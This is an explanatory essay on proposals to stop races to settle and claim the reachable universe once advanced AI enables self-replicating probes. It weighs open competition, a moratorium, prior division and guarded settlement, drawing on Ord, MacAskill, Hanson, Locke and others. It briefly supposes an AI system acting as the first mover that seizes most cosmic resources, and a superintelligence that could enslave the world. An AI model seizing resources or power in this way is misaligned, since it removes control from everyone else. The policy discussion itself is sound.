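# Prohibiting races to settle and claim the universe after advanced AI

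## What could be claimed, and why advanced AI makes the question urgent

An expansion moratorium is a temporary ban on settling space, or claiming its resources, beyond an agreed limit while the parties work out who should get what. The idea matters mainly because advanced AI could lead to machines that mine asteroids, build factories and copy themselves. With such machines, one state, company, person or AI system (the first mover) could begin expanding on a huge scale before the others, and might then keep most of the resources humanity can ever reach. Rival proposals would allow the race, divide the universe beforehand, or keep settlers at home. All of these proposals start from the same few facts about how many resources there are, how anyone could reach them, and how soon.

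### How much there is

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, less than a ten-thousandth of that, so there is a lot of room to grow on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that solar collectors on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times the energy people use now. But heat would eventually limit this growth: the paper estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. An economy that kept growing past that point would have to expand into space.

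The next step up is the Sun, which emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. That is two billion times what the Earth intercepts, and almost all of it now escapes into empty space.

The third step is the reachable universe, meaning all the galaxies that a probe could ever reach if it left now at close to the speed of light. Its edge is about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the counts are uncertain, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Together these stars emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light, a hundred billion billion times the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure of 10 billion galaxies, but the difference doesn't affect any argument about who should own them.

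These figures are upper bounds. About 98% of the matter in the sphere is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be useless too. A probe that averages half the speed of light also gets only half as far as light would, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only an eighth as many galaxies.

### Why the reachable universe has an edge

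The space between galaxies is stretching. Ord compares galaxies to marks on a rubber band. Stretching the band moves every mark away from every other, and the marks farthest apart separate fastest. Gravity holds our Local Group of 55 galaxies together, but everything beyond it is moving away at an increasing speed. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to "dark energy", an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. In the standard model, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

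Steady doubling puts most of the universe out of reach. If it had already set in, a gap of 17.3 billion light years would widen by one light year every year, exactly as fast as light can cross it, so a ray of light sent across would never get any nearer to the far side. Light would cross any smaller gap, gaining ground slowly at first and then faster, but would fall further and further behind over a larger one. Today's limit is slightly smaller, at 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion has not yet settled to its final rate. The reachable region also loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, and in about 150 billion years only the Local Group will be left.

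The physicist Jay Olson points out in *Capturing the cosmos* that settlers in seven out of eight of the galaxies that fast probes eventually reach could never send a message back to the Milky Way, so nobody here would ever learn whether they had kept to an agreement.

All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant. Measurements put it within about 10% of the value the standard model requires, according to Ord, but they do not rule out alternatives. If the universe's expansion is not really accelerating, or if dark energy behaves very differently, there could be no finite limit.

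### Probes and swarms

Building a separate fleet for each of 20 billion galaxies would be infeasible, but self-replicating probes would remove the need to. These uncrewed spacecraft would use material at their destination to build copies of themselves and further industry. Writers often call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-copying machines. A probe would land on an asteroid or small planet, set up a power supply, extract metals, build a factory, and send its copies to the next stars to do the same.

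No one knows how large a self-copying payload would have to be. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes 30 grams, on the grounds that an acorn of about a gram already contains everything needed to turn soil and sunlight into an oak and then into more acorns. Its upper bound is 500 tons, taken from a cautious 1980 design that would need 500 years to make each copy. The two figures differ by a factor of more than ten million.

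Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small spacecraft that they estimate could reproduce 70% of its own mass with current or near-term technology, though its microchips would still have to come from Earth. They identified immature AI as the main obstacle to a full-scale version, because AI at the time could neither run a chain of mines and factories by itself nor navigate and land without help from Earth. They thought these tasks might require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.

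A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) cites physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 paper in *Science* on how astronomers might detect such structures around other stars. The raw material would probably come from taking a planet apart. Mercury is the usual candidate because it is close to the Sun and has little other use. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a sheet about half a millimetre thick, which is enough for mirrors.

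The swarm would also power the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to start settling the entire reachable universe. That is far more energy than a civilisation could collect without a Dyson swarm, but a swarm could supply it easily.

### A century of progress in a decade

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. If the second assumption holds, the size of a task is no obstacle, even when the task is dismantling a planet, because machines can build the machines that do the work. Muehlhauser (2014), interviewing Sandberg about the paper in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, quoted "improved automation" as an example of what the scheme depends on. In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-replicating machines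 and AI to become available over "the next few millennia".

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a much shorter wait. They note that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI effort grows far faster. Each year, developers make a model of given ability about ten times cheaper to run and increase the hardware available to run it about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers they could field rises roughly 25-fold. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of it. Once AI does as much research as all humans together, the total will grow much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades, and could do so well within one.

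MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of technical progress in ten years. They use a standard economic model in which new ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In this model, total research effort must rise about 600-fold over the decade, a little under one doubling a year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI gives no self-reinforcing boost to AI software, yet research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after parity. Research effort rises far more in the scenario where AI does speed up its own improvement, which is the core of what people mean by an "intelligence explosion". They put the odds of that feedback at roughly even.

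The margin looks enormous, but most of it is in thinking, which is only part of research. The paper concedes that drug trials and particle physics would lag, but argues that progress could still average a century's worth because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance faster. That may be right about the average, but it helps little with a space probe, which needs mines, furnaces, chip plants and engines that engineers have repeatedly built, tested and rebuilt. The paper's other replies carry more weight here. Abundant AI would make each experiment much more informative, and robots could run many experiments at once. Even so, the tenfold allowance for physical bottlenecks is an assumption, and the case for probes within a decade of parity depends heavily on it.

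The second half of the argument is that AI could make industry grow explosively. Today it cannot, because people have to build and run the machines and there are only so many people. If AI and dextrous robots replaced nearly all of that labour, factories could build factories, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. They think output might double every few years or even every few months, and note that living things double in days or weeks. Humans would have to help build the first good robots, so the start would be gradual.

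Industry that keeps doubling could build a Dyson swarm surprisingly quickly. Going from the 12 trillion watts that humanity uses now to the Sun's whole output takes about 45 doublings, which would take 45 years at one doubling a year, or a little over eleven years at one every three months. Shortages and launch limits would presumably slow this, and not everyone accepts that the process can start at all. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) judges a fully robotic, independent factory to be beyond present technology. It suggests that only a civilisation that already had a Dyson sphere might build one, in the very distant future, and proposes factories closely supervised by astronauts instead. The disagreement is about whether AI can do the astronauts' work.

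Forecasters differ by decades on when advanced AI might arrive. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, one question asks for the date of the first general AI system, which must among other things pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. In February 2025 the community's median answer, cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, was mid-2030. By July 2026 it had slipped to October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Part of the gap arises because the institute sets a higher bar, requiring AI to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But even 2050 is soon compared with the millennia considered in the subject's leading paper thirteen years ago.

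### The worry, and four answers to it

People worry that an early launch may settle who owns the universe before anyone has agreed on it. *Space governance*, a profile from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fast scenario in which one burst of self-replicating probes goes on to occupy most of the places anyone will ever occupy, with little chance of undoing the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the first allocation could also be the last, because star systems appear to take far fewer resources to defend than to conquer (defence dominance). They see the same danger within the solar system, where a country that took most of the Sun's energy could come to dominate other countries without attacking them or even making them poorer. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate celestial bodies but offers only general guidance on settling them. Olson observes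 that slightly faster probes sent later would overtake the early ones, so the first to launch could lose. He thinks this gives whoever goes first a motive to prevent any later launch.

There are four positions on this problem. Supporters of open competition would let whoever takes a resource first keep it. Supporters of an expansion moratorium would forbid unilateral settlement and claiming beyond an agreed limit until the claims are resolved. Supporters of prior division would allocate rights to the reachable universe among the claimants before anyone sets out. A fourth group holds that distant settlements are dangerous however the claims are divided, and would either require a guard to go with each group of settlers to keep the settlement from becoming a threat, or forbid settlers to leave at all.

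## The case for open competition

Open competition needs no treaty, and it is what the world will get if nobody agrees on anything else. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), calls it "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company grabs space resources first keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this is "reasonably likely" to happen. The people who could negotiate an alternative don't discuss one seriously, presumably because they see rapid expansion as vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. He expects that by the time they change their minds, there may be only a few years left. But he also judges seizers keepers "very unlikely to be the best way of doing things" and warns that it could squander almost all the value the future might hold.

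In his blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that a future world government will want to ban interstellar colonisation and that rebels will try to evade the ban. This is mostly a forecast, though it too is easy to misread as advocacy. He gives his own preferences in other posts, which are about competition in general. Few writers, if any, argue outright that a first mover should keep the whole reachable universe. Anyone making the case for free launches has to assemble it from arguments about property, investment, government power and survival, and these arguments don't all support the same regime.

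### Owning what you work on

The oldest argument for open competition comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke wanted to explain how a person could, without everyone's consent, come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone. He started from the claim that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. Someone who picks an apple or ploughs a field mixes his labour with something unowned, so anyone who then took the apple would be taking his labour too. Locke added that labour creates most of a thing's value. By his estimate, a cultivated acre yields at least ten times as much as an equally fertile acre left wild, so a farmer who encloses land adds to what mankind has to live on.

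Locke's argument fits space better than it fitted America, one of his main examples, because people already lived in America and, as far as anyone knows, nobody lives on the asteroids. The ore in an asteroid is also worth nothing until someone extracts it. The argument still applies if machines do the work, since Locke counted the turf his servant had cut and the grass his horse had bitten as his own. That would change if the machines were persons. MacAskill raises the possibility of giving AI systems ownership of themselves, and on Locke's premises a self-owning probe would own whatever it settled, leaving nothing for whoever launched it.

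The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether an astronaut whose labour clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. If he owns only what he has worked on, then launching a probe gives no title to its destination. A probe bound for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would earn its owner nothing there for at least 2.5 million years. On that reading, Locke's theory does not support claiming a galaxy at launch. Latecomers would still lose out, though, if the first mover's probes reached everything before theirs did.

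Locke also required the taker to leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition usually called the Lockean proviso. He thought a man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because there is still a river left for others. At first sight, space easily meets this condition. With some 20 billion reachable galaxies and about 8 billion people, there are more than two galaxies per person, and a company that took a thousand would leave over 99.9999% of them.

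But self-replicating probes make it almost as easy to take everything as to take a thousand galaxies. If six hours of the Sun's output could start the settlement of the entire reachable universe, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, the first mover would not have to stop early for lack of resources. The proviso could fail even sooner within the solar system, because there is only one Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Earth's entire economy could not compete with a Dyson swarm, so whoever owned the swarm would control the future. The sunlight still falling on Earth would be a two-billionth of the Sun's output, too little to count as leaving "as good" for others.

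Defenders of first possession can reply that the strict proviso would prevent anyone from ever owning any part of a finite resource. Nozick imagined a resource running out. The last person to take some leaves nothing for the next, which violates the proviso. The person before him therefore left him nothing he could rightfully take, and so violated it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier taker, back to the first. Nozick therefore settled for a weaker condition, that taking something must leave nobody worse off than if it had stayed unowned.

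A first mover might meet that condition. Nobody gets anything from Andromeda today, and an owner of billions of galaxies could be generous with only a tiny fraction of them. Others might also benefit without any generosity. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* argues that competitive growth would push most of the future's inhabitants down to subsistence, but that the remaining pockets of surplus could be far larger than our entire world.

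Even the weaker condition rules out a lot. Nozick denied that anyone may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. A country that used the Sun's output to dominate its neighbours would leave them worse off, and so might a company that took galaxies others were about to settle in common. Benjamin Pope, defending a proposal for rules against runaway colonisation in *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, objects that the selfishness of a few would permanently close off fruitful lives for astronomically many people. He thinks only an extreme libertarian could accept that. Locke was less extreme, and his theory supports many modest claims. A cap on how much any one claimant could take would respect his proviso better than unrestricted launches would.

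### Paying for the first step

People rarely spend billions developing something that others may then take from them, so investors in asteroid mining care about space law. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* describes a reading of the Outer Space Treaty on which it bars claims to celestial bodies but not ownership of extracted material. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a broader case for markets. It argues that writers on the far future pay too little attention to institutions, and proposes that markets and democracy should govern large-scale settlement. Those markets would need someone to enforce property rights, so the proposal is quite different from simply letting people take whatever they can.

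Hanson gives the general economic argument in *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk*. People can get more of what they want by expanding what is possible for everyone or by fighting over what is already possible, and he wants much stronger social norms in favour of expanding. In an ideal market, with strong property rights and free trade, people would make every improvement available to them. Anyone who wants to restrict what others do should therefore first identify a specific "market failure", where free choices leave people worse off than they need be. If they don't, Hanson suspects they just want to control other people. By this standard, a general dislike of billionaires filling the galaxy would not justify a ban.

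However, a race for the universe may well meet the standard. Hanson's examples of genuine market failure are someone experimenting with nuclear weapons in a basement near a crowded city, and a small team whose software might grow over a weekend into a superintelligence that enslaves or destroys the world. In each case a few people gamble with everyone else's future without giving them a say. A launch that permanently takes nearly everything has the same structure, even if it hurts no one at the time. And if a rival would have settled the same galaxies slightly later, most of the first mover's gain is the rival's loss, which in Hanson's terms is fighting, not expansion. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how competition might shape behaviour at such a frontier, including the waste it might cause.

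The size of the prize also weakens the incentive argument. A single star like the Sun would produce enough energy within hours to replace what all the launches used, and at least 10²¹ stars are available. The promise of one star would therefore cover the energy used, and investors would not need to be promised the rest. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* says the probes can be small, cheap and fallible, because only a small fraction need to survive and reproduce.

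Investors wouldn't wait for the payoff from settling other galaxies. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a payment due in a thousand years is worth about a twenty-thousandth of its face value today, and an investment in Andromeda could return nothing for millions of years. Most people who would launch probes at other galaxies want the universe to contain something in particular, such as their descendants, their religion or their idea of a good life, so they don't need a property right to motivate them.

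The incentive argument is much stronger for the early steps, which are expensive and uncertain. Borgue and Hein's near-term probe would still need microchips from Earth, and someone has to pay for the mines, factories and failed prototypes that come before a full replicator. Those steps would happen inside the solar system and could pay for themselves there. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a ban that stops asteroid mining, but a very weak one to a ban that only stops probes from leaving for other stars.

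### Who would enforce the ban?

Some people fear an authority that could stop every launch more than they fear any settler. A discussion titled *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* includes the observation that enforcing this rule would itself take a world government. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a national government can "vote with their feet" and leave, but nobody can leave a world government, and if it turned totalitarian the results could be catastrophic. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2005), writes that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao. A world government would have no freer neighbour to compare itself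 with, and MacAskill thinks advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely, no matter who died.

Even a benign world government might decay. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* suggests that a well-constructed world government could survive without competitive pressure. The other replies that people also want it to be competent and benevolent, and that large organisations tend towards dysfunction without such pressure. Hanson has a similar worry about whole cultures. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may be a big reason why past societies competed so much, and that this competition helped them adapt. He says he is not an "axiomatic libertarian", but he thinks coordination problems are less severe, and existing governments less competent, than supporters of more government believe.

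In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson lists the prevention of colonisation among the things he has long feared from a world government. He says that existing forms of government don't seem capable of managing a whole world, but the prospect of a competent one alarms him. His example is futarchy, his own proposal for a government that sets its goals by voting and uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A futarchy given the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while its culture drifted towards extinction.

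Hanson's forecast in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* gives another reason to doubt that a ban would be temporary. Independent colonies could let their populations explode, change their values and outcompete industries at home, and they would lower the status of whoever ran the central government. Rulers who could prevent this would have every reason to keep doing so. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson warns that a regime of waiting could continue forever.

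Self-replicating probes make a ban harder to enforce, which would probably make the enforcer harsher. A police force can let some burglars go, but Hanson points out that a single group of descendants that escapes and keeps expanding could undo every other success. One reader of his post observed that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of "supertyranny" could prevent every escape forever. That is a fair question about any permanent ban. A ban lasting a few decades would need less enforcement, but it would still have to catch nearly everyone.

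However, a first mover that dominated other countries by taking most of the Sun's energy would be the kind of power this argument warns against. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024) reviews *Dark Skies*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that expansion would speed up a drift towards an authoritarian world state, because building and running space infrastructure might require one. Milligan finds no compelling case against expansion in general, but still treats its political downsides as real. People who disliked the first mover's rule could not escape it by leaving, since it would own the places they might flee to. Distrust of concentrated power therefore favours free launches if many parties could launch at about the same time, but favours stopping a party that is years ahead.

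### Many settlements

The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković makes the most developed case for settling space, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He was replying to a 2018 paper by the philosopher Phil Torres, who had argued that settlers would diverge into many species and fight one another endlessly. Ćirković first argues that humanity is more vulnerable on one planet than it would be on many. He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid impact has about a one in 100 million chance of causing human extinction in any year, a risk that adds up over geological time. He also argues that giving up on space would leave its resources to any other intelligent species that wanted them, whatever its values.

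Ćirković then argues that independent settlements could live in peace. An attacker would have to send and supply an expedition across light years, while defenders would be better informed, better supplied and able to concentrate their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy most of what the attacker came for. Plunder would make little sense with billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Torres also mentions galaxy-destroying weapons, but Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the Milky Way's stars would take the energy equivalent of the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and at least tens of millions of years.

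Ćirković's moral objection is that Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth. If diversity inevitably leads to war, and new technology will make people on Earth far more diverse, then someone ought to suppress that diversity here too, where enemies are much easier to reach. Ćirković finds this conclusion repugnant. He blames history's worst atrocities, from the wars of religion to Stalin's purges, on attempts to impose uniformity, and he holds that freedoms are rights, not something for an authority to grant.

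This is a strong argument against staying home forever, but a weaker one against a pause. On Ćirković's own asteroid figure, waiting a thousand years would add about one chance in 100,000 of extinction. The dangers people create for themselves are probably much greater and give a better reason to hurry. But habitats on Mars or among the asteroids would protect against many of those dangers, and a moratorium on interstellar launches could permit such habitats. Humanity could therefore build the several settlements it needs to survive without having a right to seize 20 billion galaxies.

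Free launches might not produce diversity either. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a libertarian vision in which "everyone and their robot" set up different kinds of society, and criticises it as "galactic anarchy". For that to happen, many different founders would have to launch before one of them filled the available space. But Ćirković, arguing that bizarre goals would be uncommon among future beings, imagines one that wants only to build spaceships competing with another that wants only to make paperclips. The spaceship builder, he says, would win any realistic conflict and be far more likely to fill the universe with its values. If he is right, unrestricted competition would select for whoever expands most effectively, whatever else they cared about, and the defensive advantage that he expects to keep the peace would then make the winner very hard to remove.

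## The case for forbidding expansion until claims are settled

If open competition favours whoever expands most effectively, and the winner would be very hard to remove, it makes sense to stop anyone from starting until the parties have agreed who gets what. Supporters of an expansion moratorium argue roughly as follows:

1. Large-scale expansion into space would be close to irreversible.
2. No state, company, person or AI system that might soon launch has the wisdom to decide the fate of the reachable universe, or the right to decide it for everyone else.
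3. Waiting would cost little.
4. So, for now, the world should bar anyone from expanding unilaterally.

In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb gives examples of what would count as effectively irreversible: sending microbes to seed life around other stars, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching self-replicating probes. Each could continue without whoever started it. Expansion could also be hard to reverse politically. 80,000 Hours warns that if different groups rush to settle space independently, it could become far harder for humanity to agree on other matters, such as banning a powerful weapon. This warning is easier to believe than a prediction about who will hold a distant galaxy in a billion years, and it may be enough to support the first premise.

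The second premise contains separate claims about wisdom and rights. On wisdom, Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. The claim about rights doesn't depend on humanity lacking wisdom, because even a first mover with excellent values would be taking, without asking, something that others could have had.

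MacAskill describes a consideration on the other side, which is that a single ruler could be more likely to produce a good future if that requires getting several separate questions right, such as how to treat digital minds and how to use the galaxies. In a simple model, the ruler has a 50% chance of getting two such questions both right and a 50% chance of getting both wrong. Two independent decision-makers, each with a 60% chance of answering one question correctly, would both be right only 36% of the time, even though each is more reliable than the ruler. MacAskill gives several reasons not to act on this, one of which is that people who gather power should doubt that they will use it as nobly as they expect. The model also doesn't justify haste, because a sole ruler would presumably decide better after more thought too.

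On the third premise, Ord rejects what he calls a "grand strategy of haste" because only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year.

Most disputes about a moratorium concern one of these steps. People reject premise 1 if they think that faster probes would overtake the first ones or that attackers could dislodge the first settlers. Supporters of prior division reject part of premise 2 because they think today's claimants are fit to divide the universe, even if they aren't fit to decide how to use it. Premise 3 is false if delay exposes humanity to serious danger or wastes too much of what it could have had. People who think distant settlements are dangerous whoever owns them can accept all three premises but find the conclusion too weak, because agreeing on ownership would not make the settlements safe.

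The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a ban would work. Someone would have to distinguish prohibited expansion from ordinary industry, catch nearly everyone who broke the ban, and eventually lift it. The Outer Space Treaty may already do part of what a ban would do, and the history of Africa, Antarctica and the deep seabed gives some evidence about whether states obey such rules.

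### Ord's long reflection

Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. People would then work out what kind of future they want, during a period he calls the "Long Reflection". Humanity would start trying to achieve its potential only after that.

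The order matters because reflection takes time. Ord points out that at a risk of 1% per century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would carry an almost one in ten chance of catastrophe.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post examining the proposal, quotes the main passages. Ord wants to find the best kind of future for humanity. This may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or else the answer people would converge on if they reflected under ideal conditions. If some disagreements remained, he would look for the best compromise between the views, and he discusses dividing the galaxies between them. He guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on this before making any major irreversible change.

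Others have suggested much longer periods. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson collects proposals ranging from Ord's centuries, through tens of thousands of years, to the "perhaps a million years" that MacAskill mentioned in a 2018 interview. The case for some reflection doesn't depend on such figures, though they make the idea easy to mock. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post that defends a shorter version, says that Ord never meant the Long Reflection as an exact plan, and that freezing progress for a thousand years is untenable. It argues that with AI doing most of the thinking, a few years might bring more progress than humans could make in a thousand.

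The post bases its case for reflection on history. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation. Settlers today might take factory farming. It would be surprising if ours were the first society without a serious moral error. Disagreements among philosophers add to the danger, because some theories recommend what others condemn. If a population's value is its total welfare, a vast number of barely happy minds could be an excellent outcome. But on a "critical level" view, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so the same population could be worse than no population at all.

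Whether AI could shorten the process depends on what has to be finished. AI might produce and test moral arguments very quickly, but billions of people would still have to hear them, decide whether to trust them and reach some agreement with people who remained unconvinced. *Reading List Preview* raises a related worry about who the "we" in Ord's proposal is. The people who take part in a long reflection will be those who like reflecting, and they may conclude that anyone who disagrees with them hasn't reflected enough. If so, they would have no better right to decide for everyone than a first mover.

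Thinking without trying anything is also dangerous. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argued that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people keep checking them against the world, so reflection should go on alongside expansion. This is a good objection to freezing society, but it has less force against a ban on interstellar launches, which would leave people free to try new ways of living on Earth and elsewhere in the solar system.

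A moratorium on claims could also end well before humanity finished a long reflection on what it should do with the universe. The parties could agree on who owns what, or on how to decide that, while still disagreeing about almost everything else.

### MacAskill's menu of restrictions

In August 2025, MacAskill proposed policy options based on the general idea. He wants society to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which it can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. He treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia and a "grand bargain", which would split the universe between value systems, as another. To keep such options open, he suggests delaying large-scale resource extraction and settlement. Either a treaty or decisions by leading countries, especially the United States, could bring about the delay.

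The strictest option is to ban owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives the example of a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the accessible star systems and galaxies, this century. This would stop one party from taking nearly everything, but it is a cap, not a full moratorium. Three companies could still each take a third of the universe and leave nothing for everyone else.

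A requirement for multilateral approval comes closer to what supporters of a moratorium want. It would bar parties from claiming or using resources until others agreed, so it would leave a way to permit expansion later. The number of others who had to agree would matter a great deal, because giving every country a veto might stop all expansion for good. MacAskill credits Ord with a version that negotiators could insert into any new space law. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks an advocate might meet little resistance, presumably because hardly anyone now expects to need the freedom they would give up.

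Weaker options include non-binding accords and informal norms. MacAskill's example of the first is the Artemis Accords, US-led agreements on lunar exploration that more than 30 countries have signed since 2020. They show that many countries will accept non-binding principles, though these principles include a right to extract resources. Norms would take even less effort to establish. In a shorter piece, also published by Forethought, MacAskill suggests building an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty clearly forbids "seizers keepers" grabs. Public discussion of this could set the defaults for later negotiations, but a norm alone seems unlikely to restrain someone who could gain billions of galaxies by breaking it.

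Any of these restrictions could take an "if-then" form, with no effect until some event triggers it. Governments that think rapid expansion is fantasy would then lose nothing by signing. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests two triggers: the start of an intelligence explosion, or the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. The first would probably lead to arguments, because there is no agreed test for when an intelligence explosion has begun, and the country in front would have reason to deny it. The second is easier to measure, although negotiators would have to decide whether satellite services for people on Earth count. It might also come late, because if the space economy doubled every three months while Earth's economy stood still, it would grow from 1% of Earth's size to 100% in about 20 months.

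People who care little about other galaxies might still support some of these rules because limiting the industrial explosion would give institutions more time to adapt. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources would lower the explosion's ceiling by something like a billionfold.

He presents all of this as a tentative list of ideas that nobody has vetted deeply, and he thinks the world will probably not choose to delay. 80,000 Hours argues that private companies have strong incentives to go ahead, and that a serious delay could therefore require more multilateral agreement than is feasible.

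### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals might still accept a moratorium out of self-interest. Writing about the race to build superintelligence, MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The same reasoning applies to a race to claim the universe.

Suppose that countries A and B could both start expanding soon. If they race, the winner takes everything, but if they keep to a moratorium, they later split the reachable universe equally. Suppose each country values all of it at 100, half of it at 90 and none of it at 0. The second half adds little because the first already contains about ten billion galaxies.

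*Illustration with invented numbers: expected payoffs for two countries*

| Chance that A wins the race | A's payoff from racing | B's payoff from racing | Each country's payoff from a moratorium and equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 90 |

If each country is equally likely to win, both strongly prefer the moratorium, and A still prefers it with an 80% chance of winning. Once A's chance rises above 90%, A does better by racing, no matter how much B would lose. B could then offer A a larger share. A might well accept four-fifths of the universe, and B would probably prefer the remaining fifth to a 5% chance of getting everything.

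The argument is weaker if half the universe is much less good than all of it. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist may think that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. If A thought that way, it would value half the universe at 50 and would prefer racing to an equal split whenever its chances of winning were better than even. It might still accept a share that matched its chances, to avoid the losses from a race. But the two sides may disagree about those chances. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance, they will want 140% of the universe between them. No division can satisfy both unless they also expect very large losses from the race itself.

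MacAskill also appeals to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which you choose rules as if you didn't know which position you would occupy. He argues that you would then want to increase the total to be shared, not one particular person's share, and that you should often act this way even when you know who you are. This version of the argument still applies to a country that is certain to win, but it will persuade only those who care about being fair.

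Even countries that want an agreement may not keep it. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking the agreement and launching, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. MacAskill, again writing about AI, replies that each country would notice if the other sped up and could respond in kind, and that cooperation is much easier when the game repeats in this way. That seems plausible for the years spent building mines, factories and solar collectors, which are hard to hide. It is less plausible for the launch itself, because if a single launch can decide everything, there may be no later round in which to punish the country that cheated.

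Timing may be an even bigger problem. In a Forethought podcast, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A first mover needs more than rockets, and a rival with better AI or robots might catch up, but a country with that lead could already feel fairly confident of winning. If decision-makers take rapid settlement seriously only as late as MacAskill expects, they will probably have a good idea by then who is ahead. The bargain is therefore easiest to reach while most governments still think it unnecessary. This is a strong reason to prefer if-then rules, which governments could sign now while giving up almost nothing.

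### Why even a very short list of prohibitions might include this one

People who want very few global rules may still have reason to forbid expansion until claims are settled. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes a universal code that would respect property rights, prevent anyone from destroying the universe and prevent astronomical suffering, but let settlements govern themselves in almost every other way. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does little more than protect people and their property and enforce contracts. The proposal still provides for rules against racing, because a scramble to claim resources could waste much of what everyone wants and favour those with "locust" values, who seek only to acquire and consume.

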